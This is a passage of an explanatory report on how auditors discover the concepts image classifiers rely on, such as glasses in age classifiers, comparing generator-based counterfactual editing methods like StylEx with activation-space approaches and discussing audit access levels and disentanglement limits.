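# Finding the concepts an image classifier uses: editing its inputs compared with reading its latent space

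## The question, the access needed and the two families of methods

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developer trains it on labelled examples, adjusting its internal values (the weights) until its outputs match the labels. The developer doesn't specify which features of the image should matter, so the network can come to depend on any feature that accompanies the label in the training images, even one the developer would not want it to use.

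Classifiers that sort faces into "old" and "young" are a common test case. In CelebA, a public dataset often used to train them, faces with glasses are more often labelled "old". In *GIFT*, Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) found that adding glasses to "young" faces, or removing them from "old" ones, changed one such classifier's decision in roughly 10% of cases. Glasses are some evidence of age, but a young person could put on a pair to pass an age check built on this classifier more easily. How could an auditor who may not have built the classifier or thought of glasses discover this, and how much could they then claim to know?

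### Decision rule, mechanism and concept

An image classifier gives each class a score, usually scaled to look like a probability, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Scores carry more information than labels. If adding glasses to a face raises the score for "old" from 0.20 to 0.45, the label stays "young", and an auditor who sees only labels will miss the change.

The decision rule is the function from images to outputs that the classifier computes, and the mechanism is the internal computation that carries it out. Two networks can share a decision rule and differ in mechanism, much as two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same list. The decision rule determines whether the output changes when glasses appear, but not whether some group of hidden units responds to glasses and feeds the score for "old", which depends on the mechanism.

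A concept is a property of images that people can recognise and name, such as "wears glasses". Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, treat concepts as higher-level than pixels and include both objects such as cars and abstract concepts such as "night time". A classifier may have no internal counterpart for a concept people find natural, and it may respond to properties people have no word for.

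### A test with real photographs

The simplest way to test the effect of glasses is to compare photographs of the same people with and without them. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) did this at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*. They drew 16,677 pairs of photographs from webcam pictures taken at border crossings. The pairs showed 9,181 people aged 14 to 36, with glasses in one photograph and without them in the other. They then ran age estimators from many developers on both photographs. The estimators return an age in years, while the classifier in the running example returns one of two classes, but in both cases the question is whether glasses change the output.

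The effect of glasses on age estimates differed by product. Two estimators, dermalog-001 and incode-000, overestimated age more when people wore glasses. A third, yoti-001, did so only for women. Another, roc-000, overestimated age more when people didn't wear glasses, and two others markedly underestimated the age of people wearing them. A finding about one classifier is therefore weak evidence about another.

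NIST calls this a "closed box" study because its staff looked only at outputs. Under the rules in NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation Age Estimation*, developers submit compiled software and NIST runs it on photographs that are not public.

Two photographs of the same person with and without glasses also differ in other ways, and averaging over thousands of pairs removes only the differences that are unrelated to glasses. If people tend to wear glasses on days when they look tired, the result also includes the effect of tiredness. The auditor must also think of glasses beforehand and have suitable pairs. Pairs taken a short time apart won't work for a receding hairline, because it changes too slowly. These limits are a reason to make the second photograph artificially.

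### Generators

A generator is a separate model that creates or edits images. Two kinds matter here.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained together. One turns a list of numbers into an image, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these images from real ones. The first network learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

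A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. In training, the developer adds noise to real images and the model learns to remove it. To edit a photograph, an auditor can add some noise to it and guide the model as it removes the noise, for instance with a written instruction.

A GAN builds an image from a list of numbers, which is a point in its latent space. Moving the point slightly changes the image slightly, and in a good generator a single coordinate may control one visible feature, such as glasses or pupil size. Many diffusion models also work in a latent space, generating a compressed version of the image and then converting it to pixels.

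### Grades of access

What an auditor can do depends on what the owner of the classifier will show. For image classifiers it helps to distinguish four grades:

- **Labels.** The auditor submits images and receives the predicted class.
- **Scores.** The auditor also receives the numbers behind the label, and so can see changes too small to alter it.
- **Gradients.** The auditor can compute how each score would respond to a tiny change in every pixel, which shows at once in which direction to change an image.
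- **Activations.** The auditor can read the values of the classifier's hidden units for any image.

In this report, black-box access covers labels and scores, and white-box access covers weights, gradients and activations. Usage elsewhere varies, especially for "grey-box" access, which falls between the two. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for any limited view of the inner workings, which may include some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and other traces of deployment, without the model's weights. Readers of an audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore can't tell which kind the auditors had.

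According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a company's internal teams usually have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have grey- or white-box access. Outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users usually have black-box access. *AI Forensics* instead treats an external regulator called in after an incident as the typical black-box investigator. The two accounts are compatible if the first refers to regulators with standing powers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often get only black-box access to the most advanced AI systems, at the developer's discretion.

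Casper and colleagues describe one intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run arbitrary analyses on the owner's system but cannot copy its parameters. Because the auditor could read activations without holding the parameters, a company would have less reason to refuse access.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because the evidence it provides clearly comes from the system under test. They add that it cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues are less satisfied with black-box access because there are too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors test the ones they happen to think of, and this choice influences the result.

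Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the trade-off by training small networks as auditors and varying what they received. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average outputs for two groups. More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from outputs. A second task was to detect an owner who answers a query with the classifier's response to some other input. Auditing networks that received only labels did no better than chance, and adding scores and hidden layers helped.

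Those classifiers took five numbers as input, not images, and neither task involved searching for an unknown concept. Still, the first result should roughly carry over to image classifiers. Whether glasses change the output is also a question about outputs, so more test images may well help answer it more than access to the classifier's internals would. The second result shows that a black-box auditor has to trust that the classifier answering the queries is the one in use.

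### Two meanings of "latent space"

Papers on finding concepts use "latent space" to mean two things. In *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced the GAN-based method StylEx, the latent space belongs to the generator. Casper and colleagues use "latent space attacks" to mean changes to the hidden activations of the model under audit. Zablocki and colleagues also apply the term to the neural network whose decisions they want to explain. From here on, "generator latent space" means the first and "activation space" means the second.

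The difference determines what access an auditor needs. The generator is the auditor's own tool, so the auditor can inspect its coordinates even if the classifier's owner keeps the classifier's internals secret. The auditor changes a coordinate, submits the new image to the classifier and records the output. If the change adds glasses and the score for "old" rises, the auditor has learned something about the decision rule but nothing about the mechanism. Activation space is inside the classifier, so an auditor cannot read it from labels and scores alone. An auditor could train a substitute to imitate the classifier and read the substitute's activations, but any mechanism found there would belong to the substitute.

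Not every method that generates images is a black-box method. StylEx searches its latent space using only the classifier's outputs, but it first trains its generator with a loss computed through the classifier, and minimising such a loss usually requires gradients. Many diffusion methods also need gradients. In classifier guidance, a classifier steers each step of noise removal towards the desired class. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this as the more common choice in related work. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to decide where to change the image, and Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) combine such gradients with a latent diffusion model in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*.

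| Where the auditor looks for the concept | What the auditor does | Access to the classifier | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing photographs | Compares pairs with and without the concept | Labels or scores | Hanaoka and colleagues |
| Generator latent space | Moves one coordinate and watches the output | Scores; gradients if the classifier helps train the generator | *Explaining in Style* |
| Images from a guided diffusion model | Pushes an image towards another class and inspects what changed | Usually gradients | *MaskDiME* |
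| A list of concepts in words | Edits images to add or remove each concept | Labels or scores | The testing stage of Zablocki and colleagues |
| Activation space | Looks for directions that correspond to concepts | Activations, often gradients | Concept activation vectors |

### Counterfactual images and adversarial examples

A counterfactual image is a changed version of an image that receives a different output from the classifier. *Explaining in Style* describes a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the output would have been different if the input had been another image, where the difference between the two images is easy to explain. For a cat classifier, the statement might be that larger pupils would lower the probability of "cat" by 10%. An arbitrary picture of a dog also gets a different output, but it differs from the original in too many ways to show which difference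 mattered.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The two are close relatives. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that the same optimisation can produce both:

```
choose x' to minimise   d(x, x') + λ · d'(f(x'), y)
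```

Here x is the original image, x' the changed one, f the classifier and y the desired output. The first term keeps the change small, the second pulls the classifier's output towards y, and λ sets the balance between them. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derived bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

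Freiesleben nevertheless defines counterfactuals and adversarial examples differently. A counterfactual, in the strict sense, is the closest input with a different output, and that output may be correct. An adversarial example must be misclassified, though it need not be the closest. A classifier that is never wrong could therefore have counterfactuals, such as a "3" redrawn until it really is a "9", but no adversarial examples. With real image classifiers, searching for a counterfactual tends to produce an adversarial example, because the training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images and the classifier is unreliable just outside that part.

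This distinction is awkward for the auditor in the running example. If drawing glasses on a young face changes the label to "old", the image is misclassified, because the person is still young. If the change also counts as small, the image is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition. Yet it is the image the auditor wants, because people can see and name the change. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) makes a similar contrast between adversarial work on images, which aims for a change nobody can perceive, and counterfactual work, which aims for a sparse one. Freiesleben replies that such aims depend on the user and cannot define counterfactuals or adversarial examples. That seems right as a matter of definition, but an auditor looking for concepts still has to sort images by whether the change is visible and nameable, which can't be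 determined from the true label.

Keeping the edited image close to the original, as Freiesleben insists, also helps identify which change affected the output. If an edit adds both glasses and grey hair to a face and the output changes, the two together were enough to change it, but the hair may have contributed nothing.

### The causal concept effect

One counterfactual image concerns one face. To say how much glasses matter to the classifier in general, an auditor needs an average, and Yash Goyal, Feder and colleagues supplied the standard one. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), an image I and a classifier f, the causal concept effect is

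```
CaCE(C, f) = E_g[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E_g[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ]
```

E stands for the average over images, and g for the process that produces them. The operator "do", from the theory of causation, means that someone sets the concept from outside and leaves everything else as it was. The formula therefore compares the same faces with and without glasses. Without "do", it would compare people who wear glasses with people who do not, and those who wear them are older on average.

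The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which fails for concepts that exclude each other. Under this definition, the effect also depends on g. Glasses pasted on with a drawing tool may have a different effect from glasses in a real photograph. The effect also depends on the mix of people. For an estimator like yoti-001, where the pattern appeared only in women, an average over both sexes would not show who is affected.

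The causal concept effect also differs from the flip rate, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes after an edit. Suppose that adding glasses to 100 faces changes 15 labels from "young" to "old" and 5 from "old" to "young". The flip rate is 20%, but the causal concept effect, computed on labels, is 10 percentage points because flips in opposite directions cancel. Zablocki and colleagues' figure for glasses, 10.5% before rounding, is a net effect of this kind, so at least that share of decisions must have changed. The section on measurement covers how inaccurate such numbers become when the edit alters more than the concept.

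### Proposing a concept and testing it

To find out that a classifier depends on glasses, somebody or something has to propose glasses, and then somebody has to test whether glasses change the output. These two steps are easy to confuse. Proposals usually come from things that occur together, but co-occurrence is a poor guide to effects. Yash Goyal and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale by training a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. With enough training data, the network gave the same prediction whichever colour a bar had, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. However, a test based on concept activation vectors, which are directions in activation space, gave colour a score of 1.0.

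The old/young classifier shows the same thing in a milder form. Zablocki and colleagues first scored each proposed concept by how much its presence reveals about the predicted label. A receding hairline scored 29.9% and glasses 16.5%. When they edited the images, glasses had the larger effect, at 10.5% compared with 6.5% for the hairline.

Proposing a wrong concept wastes some queries, but a sound test will reject it. A concept that nobody proposes is never tested, and no number of queries about wrinkles will reveal that the classifier uses glasses. Proposing and testing can also be done with different levels of access. The owner's engineers might propose concepts from the activations, and an outside auditor who sees only the labels could test all of them.

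## Searching the latent space of an image generator

An auditor who has not thought to test for glasses needs another way to discover that the classifier uses them. A generator's latent space can help, because changing any one of its coordinates edits the image, and the auditor can try each edit on the classifier. Much of the work on this idea builds on StylEx, which a team at Google introduced in *Explaining in Style*.

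### How StylEx trains its generator

StylEx starts from StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic images. StyleGAN2 turns random numbers into an intermediate vector, w. Each block of the network, from coarse resolution to fine, then applies its own linear transformation to w to get the "style" numbers that control what the block draws. Together these numbers make up the StyleSpace. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman had earlier found that single StyleSpace coordinates tend to control single visible attributes, so StylEx searches the StyleSpace.

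An ordinary StyleGAN2 generates invented faces. StylEx adds an encoder, E, which computes w for a real photograph x, so the generator G can redraw the photograph and an auditor can edit it. StylEx also appends the classifier's output for the photograph, C(x), to w, so the style numbers depend directly on that output. The redrawn image is x' = G(E(x), C(x)).

The encoder, generator and discriminator train together, and the loss has four parts:

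```
Loss  = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_rec = ‖x' − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x', x) + ‖E(x') − E(x)‖₁
L_cls = KL( C(x') ‖ C(x) )
```

- **L_adv**, the usual GAN loss, falls as the discriminator takes more redrawn images for real ones.
- **L_reg** comes from StyleGAN2 and keeps equal steps in the latent space producing roughly equal changes in the image.
- **L_rec** keeps the redrawn image close to the original in three ways: pixel by pixel, by LPIPS (a measure of how different two images look to people) and by comparing the encoder's output for the two images.
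- **L_cls** compares the classifier's probabilities for the two images and is zero when they agree.

StylEx needs gradients because of the last term, L_cls. To reduce it, the training procedure must compute how a change in the generator's weights alters the image, and then how the altered image changes the classifier's output. Appending C(x) to w and running the later search require only the classifier's scores, so the auditor needs white-box access only while the generator trains.

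### The search: AttFind

The search procedure, AttFind, looks for coordinates that push images towards a chosen class. For the class "old" it runs as follows:

1. Take a set of N images that the classifier does not label "old".
2. For each image and each of the K style coordinates, move the coordinate a fixed amount up and then down, redraw the image, and record how much the score for "old" changes. (AttFind uses the logit, which is the score before the classifier scales it into a probability.)
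3. Average the changes over all the images. Discard any coordinate that raises the average in both directions.
4. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
5. Remove every image on which that single change raised the score by more than a threshold.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the remaining images until the list has M coordinates or no images are left.

Step 5 keeps the list varied by letting in concepts that matter only for a minority of faces. If changing white hair strongly affects the classifier's output for most faces, the next coordinate is chosen for its effect on the faces where white hair had little effect. The search needs about 2KN queries, because later rounds can reuse the changes recorded in the first.

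The average in step 3 resembles the causal concept effect, and *Explaining in Style* describes it as an estimate of an average causal effect. But the intervention sets a coordinate, so the average is the effect of glasses only if setting that coordinate adds glasses and changes nothing else.

An auditor can also look for the coordinates that affect how the classifier labels a single photograph. One method ranks the coordinates by their effect on that image alone. The other changes coordinates one at a time, each time choosing the one that moves the score furthest toward a different label given the changes already made, and stops when the label flips. The second method suits cases where no single attribute has much effect. For one diseased leaf, three changes that each moved the score a little were together enough to change the label to healthy.

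For a classifier of perceived age, the supplement to *Explaining in Style* lists the top eight coordinates as skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses, dark or white hair, lip thickness and position, bangs, eye makeup, and white or dark facial hair. Glasses ranked third without anybody proposing them. AttFind returns only a coordinate number and a direction, so people named the coordinates after looking at the edited images.

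### Flip rates and the retina result

The StylEx team tested whether changing a few coordinates is enough to change a classifier's decision. They changed up to ten coordinates for each of 1,000 randomly chosen images per classifier and counted how many images switched class. They also tested two reduced versions of the method, both using a standard StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier. One chose coordinates with AttFind, and the other with Wu and colleagues' method, which picks those whose values differ most between images with different labels.

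| Classifier | Generator trained with the classifier, AttFind | Standard generator, AttFind | Standard generator, coordinates chosen by label differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy/sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats/dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

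On faces, nearly all the improvement comes from choosing coordinates by their effect on the classifier's output. Using AttFind instead of label differences raised the flip rate for age from 16.9% to 93.0%, while training the generator with the classifier added less than one percentage point. A black-box auditor of a face classifier could therefore run AttFind on a standard face generator, using only the classifier's scores, with very little loss.

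Training the generator without using the classifier failed for the retina classifier, which detects diabetic macular edema, a swelling in the retina, from small signs in photographs of the back of the eye. The generator drew only healthy-looking retinas, so changing coordinates with AttFind never produced a sign of disease and never changed the classifier's decision. AttFind cannot show that a classifier uses a feature if the generator cannot draw that feature.

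An auditor who sees a flip rate of zero knows that something is wrong, but a partial failure would be harder to notice. Suppose a face generator draws hair and skin well but smooths away a faint scar that the classifier also uses. Changing hair and skin might still flip 90% of the labels. That flip rate shows that the coordinates found are enough to change most decisions, but not whether the classifier also uses something else. One simple check is to compare the classifier's scores for the original photographs with its scores for the generator's unedited redrawn versions. If the scores differ, the generator has lost or altered something the classifier responds to. The check needs no gradients, but it can't detect a feature that is also missing from the auditor's photographs.

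Ten changes were too few for cats and dogs because the two animals differ in so many ways. With 40 changes, the flip rate rose to 94%.

### Whether people can name the coordinates

Flip rates don't measure whether a coordinate means anything to a person. Any redrawing that gets the right score lowers L_cls, even if the changes responsible are too faint to see. The StylEx team therefore ran two user studies.

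In the first study, participants saw two animations of one attribute changing and had to pick which of two further animations showed the same change, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For perceived gender, they were right 96% of the time with StylEx coordinates and 78.3% with Wu and colleagues' coordinates. The figures were 98.3% and 85% for perceived age, and 93.3% and 65% for cats and dogs. The two methods did about equally well on leaves, at 91.6% and 91%. The team did not run this study on the retina classifier, where the classifier loss had made the most difference. For that classifier, they relied on the resemblance between the top coordinates and known signs of disease.

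In the second study, participants described each change in one to four words. The supplement prints six people's answers for one of the age coordinates, and all six used the word "glasses". Five of them described a change of size, such as "bigger glasses" or "glasses become smaller", but the supplement labels the coordinate "Add/Remove Glasses". For someone running an age check, a classifier that responds to large frames is a different problem from one that responds to any glasses, and the shared word "glasses" doesn't show which of the two the auditor has found.

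van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, tried to replicate the work. They rebuilt the network in different software, loaded the original weights for the age classifier and found the same top four attributes. Their 30 participants matched animations correctly 94% of the time for gender and 97.8% for age, although the age animations came from the original team's supplement. In the naming task, participants agreed little on how to describe a change in skin colour, and only 37% used the most common word, "bright". Skin pigmentation is the age classifier's top attribute, so its most influential coordinate may be among the hardest to name.

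The training was harder to reproduce. Google could not release its training code, and the original team told van de Geijn and colleagues that training had taken about a week on eight GPUs. The replicators trained a small version on handwritten digits and found the process unstable, with some runs never converging. In the run they present, the classifier always output "8", which they said amounted to training without a classifier. They therefore confirmed the search and the readability of its results, but not the benefit of training the generator with the classifier, which the retina result depends on. A second team, whose paper has the same title, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, also had to rewrite the training code and trained models on three datasets.

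### Global Counterfactual Directions

StylEx needs gradients and, for images other than faces, a new generator for each classifier. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) needs neither. Its generator is a diffusion autoencoder, which represents an image with two codes. A short semantic code, typically 512 numbers, holds most of what a person would mention about the picture. A second code, as large as the image, holds details such as the arrangement of single hairs. The method searches for a direction in the space of semantic codes and leaves the second code unchanged.

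The search starts from a single source image:

1. Encode the image and add many small random changes to its semantic code.
2. Generate an image from each changed code. Record the classifier's score for it and its LPIPS distance from the original.
3. Train a small network, the proxy, to predict both numbers from the code.
4. Compute the gradient of the proxy's predictions. This gives the direction in which the score should fall fastest for the least visible change.
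5. Move any other image's code along the same direction, try a range of step sizes, and keep the best result.

Step 4 uses gradients only from the proxy, which is the auditor's own model, so the auditor needs only scores from the classifier. Working from one image still takes many queries, because the proxy learns from the classifier's responses to many altered versions of that image.

A direction found on one face also worked on others, though there was no obvious reason it should. A single direction flipped 96.0% of decisions on age and 97.5% on smiling in CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution set of celebrity faces. The generator in that test had trained on a different collection of faces, so the method needed no access to the classifier's training data. Two versions of ACE, a counterfactual method that uses the classifier's gradients, flipped 95.0% on both tasks. The choice of source image made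 little difference. Five source images gave a mean flip rate of 96.4% on age, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On chest X-rays, the rates ranged from 74.7% for lung lesions to 91.4% for lung opacity.

Sobieski and Biecek also use the proxy to find more directions. They compute its second derivatives and take the directions in which its predictions curve most, which are at right angles to one another. For smiling, the best three flipped 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of decisions, and changed the cheeks and mouth in different ways.

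A direction can flip nearly every decision without identifying a concept. Sobieski and Biecek report that it is hard to name one attribute that the age direction changes in every image. It changed the skin and mouth area in a woman's face but the upper lip in two men's faces, perhaps because older men in the data more often have moustaches. Directions from different source images also changed faces in noticeably different ways, though they flipped about the same number of labels. The method gives an auditor many before-and-after pairs, but someone still has to work out what they have in common.

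Sobieski and Biecek offer one aid, a heat map of which changed pixels mattered. They generate a series of images x₁, x₂, ... between the original x and an endpoint x' with a score near zero, and give pixel i the value

```
(x_i − x'_i) · (1/m) · Σ_k  [ f(x_{k+1}) − f(x_k) ] / [ x_{k+1,i} − x_{k,i} ]
```

where m is the number of steps. In their example the map highlights the teeth and the tip of the nose, and almost ignores changes to a hair clip and the eyes. That looks sensible, but the formula is weak support for it. Take two pixels that each change at a steady rate along the series, one in the teeth and one in the hair clip. The size of the step cancels, and both receive the same value, equal to the total change in score, whether or not the classifier uses them. The classifier has only ever scored whole images in which both pixels changed together, so its outputs can't say which pixel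 was responsible. To find out, the auditor would have to change the teeth without the hair clip.

### Concepts from series of counterfactual images

Another approach generates counterfactual images, then looks for concepts in them. *Generating Counterfactual Trajectories with Latent Diffusion Models for Concept Discovery* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses. The method, CDCT, has three steps.

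The first step steers a diffusion model with the classifier's gradients. The model is a version of Stable Diffusion that the team had trained further on skin images. It adds some noise to a photograph and removes it in ten stages. At each stage the procedure previews the finished image, calculates how to change it to favour the target diagnosis, and adjusts the latent code accordingly. The previews form a trajectory from the original to the counterfactual. The team collected about 1.86 million images, using seven target diagnoses for each of 23,868 photographs.

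In the second step, they trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on these images. A VAE compresses an image to a few numbers, called latent coordinates, and reconstructs the image from them. A training penalty encourages the coordinates to vary independently. Because the training images differ mainly in ways that change the classifier's score, the coordinates should capture what the classifier responds to. The third step is a modified AttFind, which sets each coordinate to seven values from −3 to 3 and records the classifier's score. Only the first step needs the classifier's gradients.

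The counterfactuals reached the target diagnosis every time, compared with 87% for an earlier diffusion method, DiME. For the concepts, Varshney and colleagues report a "success rate", the share of images on which the edit raised the probability of the target class by any amount. Darkening the lesion and the skin around it raised the probability of melanoma in 84% of images, and adding dark corners did so in 73%. A white patch at the centre of the lesion raised the probability of dermatofibroma, a benign growth, in 65%. These figures are much weaker evidence than flip rates of the same size, because a coordinate that was equally likely to raise or lower the probability would score about 50%.

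Still, some of the concepts have independent support. Earlier researchers had noticed the dark corners as an artefact of this image collection, and doctors know the white patch as a sign of dermatofibroma. Reddening the image made the classifier more likely to diagnose an ordinary mole, and the team found that mole photographs have the reddest skin in the dataset. This makes it plausible that the classifier learned to use redness, although a correlation in the training data can't confirm it.

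*Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, no longer assumes that a concept must lie along one coordinate. Its method, CDLC, encodes each original image and its final counterfactual with Stable Diffusion's encoder and subtracts one code from the other, which gives 4,096 numbers describing what changed. CDLC scales these differences to the same length, sorts them into five to eight clusters per diagnosis, and treats the average of each cluster as a concept direction.

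The six directions the team presents had success rates of 70% to 85%, again counting any rise in probability. The appendix gives a stricter measure, the share of images for which at least one direction raised the probability by 0.05 or more. This share was only 41% for squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, with five directions, and 78% for melanoma, with eight. The success rate also depends on how far the auditor moves along a direction. For one direction, increasing this step size raised the rate from 52% to 70% but made the images less realistic.

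CDLC's final search for concepts took 15 minutes, compared with 80 for CDCT, which makes it about 5.3 times faster. CDLC also stores 4.6 times less data. Generating the counterfactuals took more than 40 hours with either method, so the main practical advantage for an auditor is that CDLC doesn't require training a VAE.

CDLC's edits often turned lesions pink or violet, whatever the target diagnosis. Varshney and colleagues give three possible reasons: a tendency of the diffusion model, a colour correlation that the classifier learned, or a real medical sign. They did not run tests that could distinguish these, such as repeating the analysis in greyscale. They say they do not count colour alone as a concept, but three of their six concept names include "pinkish" or "purplish". If the colour comes from the diffusion model, those names partly describe that model rather than the classifier.

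### Whether one coordinate is one concept

AttFind and CDCT change one coordinate at a time, on the assumption that each corresponds to one concept. Researchers call a latent space with this property disentangled. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that training on images alone can't guarantee a disentangled space.

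A small example contains the main idea. Suppose that faces vary in only two ways, glasses (z₁) and grey hair (z₂), and that the two are independent and follow the same bell curve. Now define two new coordinates:

```
u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2        u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2
```

The coordinates u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second generator could convert them back to z₁ and z₂ and draw the same faces equally often. Each coordinate of the first generator controls one concept, but changing u₁ in the second changes both glasses and grey hair. We can't distinguish the two generators from unlabelled faces, however many we collect, because their output is the same.

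The theorem extends this from bell curves to any set of two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. There are always infinitely many ways to replace the factors with new coordinates that each depend on every factor, without changing the distribution. A method trained only on images therefore needs a further assumption, built into the model or true of the data, to find the right coordinates.

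To test how well the assumptions in existing methods work, Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six types of VAE on seven datasets of simple images whose true factors were known, and scored how well each model separated the factors. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variation in scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random numbers at the start of training. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Settings that did best on one dataset and measure did at least as well as a random choice only 55% of the time on another dataset and measure.

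These findings may not fully apply to StylEx, because the theorem concerns arbitrary generators and the experiments did not include GANs. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of the same work, allows that real data may have structure that well-chosen assumptions can exploit, and StyleGAN2's design may embody such an assumption. StylEx also learns from a classifier, but this extra information is of limited help. Glasses and grey hair both raise the score for "old", so training on the score can lead the generator to represent both without separating them.

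The user study is the best evidence that StylEx coordinates are separate concepts. Flip rates can't show this, because a coordinate that mixes two concepts may flip labels just as well as a coordinate for only one. The mixing matters most when the classifier uses only one of the two concepts. Suppose u₁ controls both grey hair and glasses, but the classifier responds only to grey hair. Moving u₁ still raises the score for "old", and an auditor who notices the glasses first will wrongly conclude that the classifier uses them.

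In CDCT, Varshney and colleagues set their VAE to favour accurate reconstruction over independent coordinates, because lesions differ in fine texture. One coordinate was then highly relevant to every diagnosis, but the changes it made to the images were too muddled to interpret.

Locatello and colleagues name some ways forward despite their impossibility result: letting the learner intervene in the scene, telling it which images share a factor, or using the order of frames in a video. For an auditor, the nearest equivalent is a set of labelled examples.

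### Disentangled diffusion autoencoders

Methods from 2026 differ in how much access to the classifier they need. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the latent codes of a large pretrained generator as it produces an image. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) avoids gradients at the editing stage and explicitly addresses entanglement.

The DiDAE method represents an image by its embedding in a general-purpose vision model such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. A diffusion decoder turns embeddings back into images. Before decoding, the auditor can change the embedding separately along each direction in a "dictionary", a set of directions at right angles to one another. If labelled examples are available, DiDAE rotates the dictionary to align its directions with the labels as closely as possible. Otherwise,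 it uses the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

To study a particular classifier, DiDAE first fits a linear approximation to its outputs: a vector w such that w·z is positive for one class and negative for the other, where z is the embedding. For each dictionary direction v, it then computes the step that exactly reverses the sign:

```
z' = z − 2 · (w·z / w·v) · v        so that        w·z' = −w·z
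```

DiDAE is fast because it replaces the search with one formula. On CelebA faces, it produced about 12 counterfactuals a second, while three gradient-based methods produced 0.02 or fewer. But the formula flips the approximation's prediction along every direction v for which w·v is not exactly zero. If a direction barely affects the classifier, the formula takes a very large step along it. The flip is therefore not evidence that the classifier uses the concept, and the auditor has to test the decoded image on the real classifier.

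Bender and Morik counted a flip only if a second network, trained from scratch to imitate the classifier, also changed its prediction. This is meant to exclude adversarial changes that fool only one set of weights. On a hair-colour classifier, 42.0% of DiDAE's counterfactuals passed, against 26.5% for ACE and 92.0% for SCE, a slower method that uses gradients. Bender and Morik call SCE's lead slight, but its rate is more than twice DiDAE's. On classifiers that consist of a linear layer on top of CLIP, where the linear approximation is exact, 49.0% of DiDAE's counterfactuals passed, against 11.5% for ACE.

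One of Bender and Morik's tests reproduces the two-coordinate example almost exactly. The images showed a small square on a plain background, and varied in the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. Without labels, DiDAE found one direction for each brightness, but its other two directions mixed horizontal and vertical movement. They point out that this is not strictly an error. Two diagonal axes can describe a position just as well as a horizontal and a vertical axis can, and nothing in the images favours either pair. Labels would settle the choice, but an auditor can only supply labels for concepts they have already thought of, such as glasses.

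## Turning pairs of counterfactual images into a rule stated in words

A counterfactual image usually differs from its original in several ways at once, so the pair doesn't show which change altered the classifier's output. Zablocki and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts from dashboard-camera images whether the car can turn right. In the edited image, which the classifier labels "cannot turn right", parked cars have appeared on both sides of the road, the buildings and streetlights are closer, the sky is cloudier and the dashboard is brighter. Any of these changes, alone or in combination, could have changed the label.

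Even a pair with a single change can be ambiguous. If a red metal ball turns brown and the label changes, the classifier may respond to red objects, to red metal objects or to brown ones. Comparing many pairs should help, since changes that don't matter to the classifier ought to vary from one pair to the next, though this depends on how the auditor produces the pairs.

### Producing pairs from labels alone

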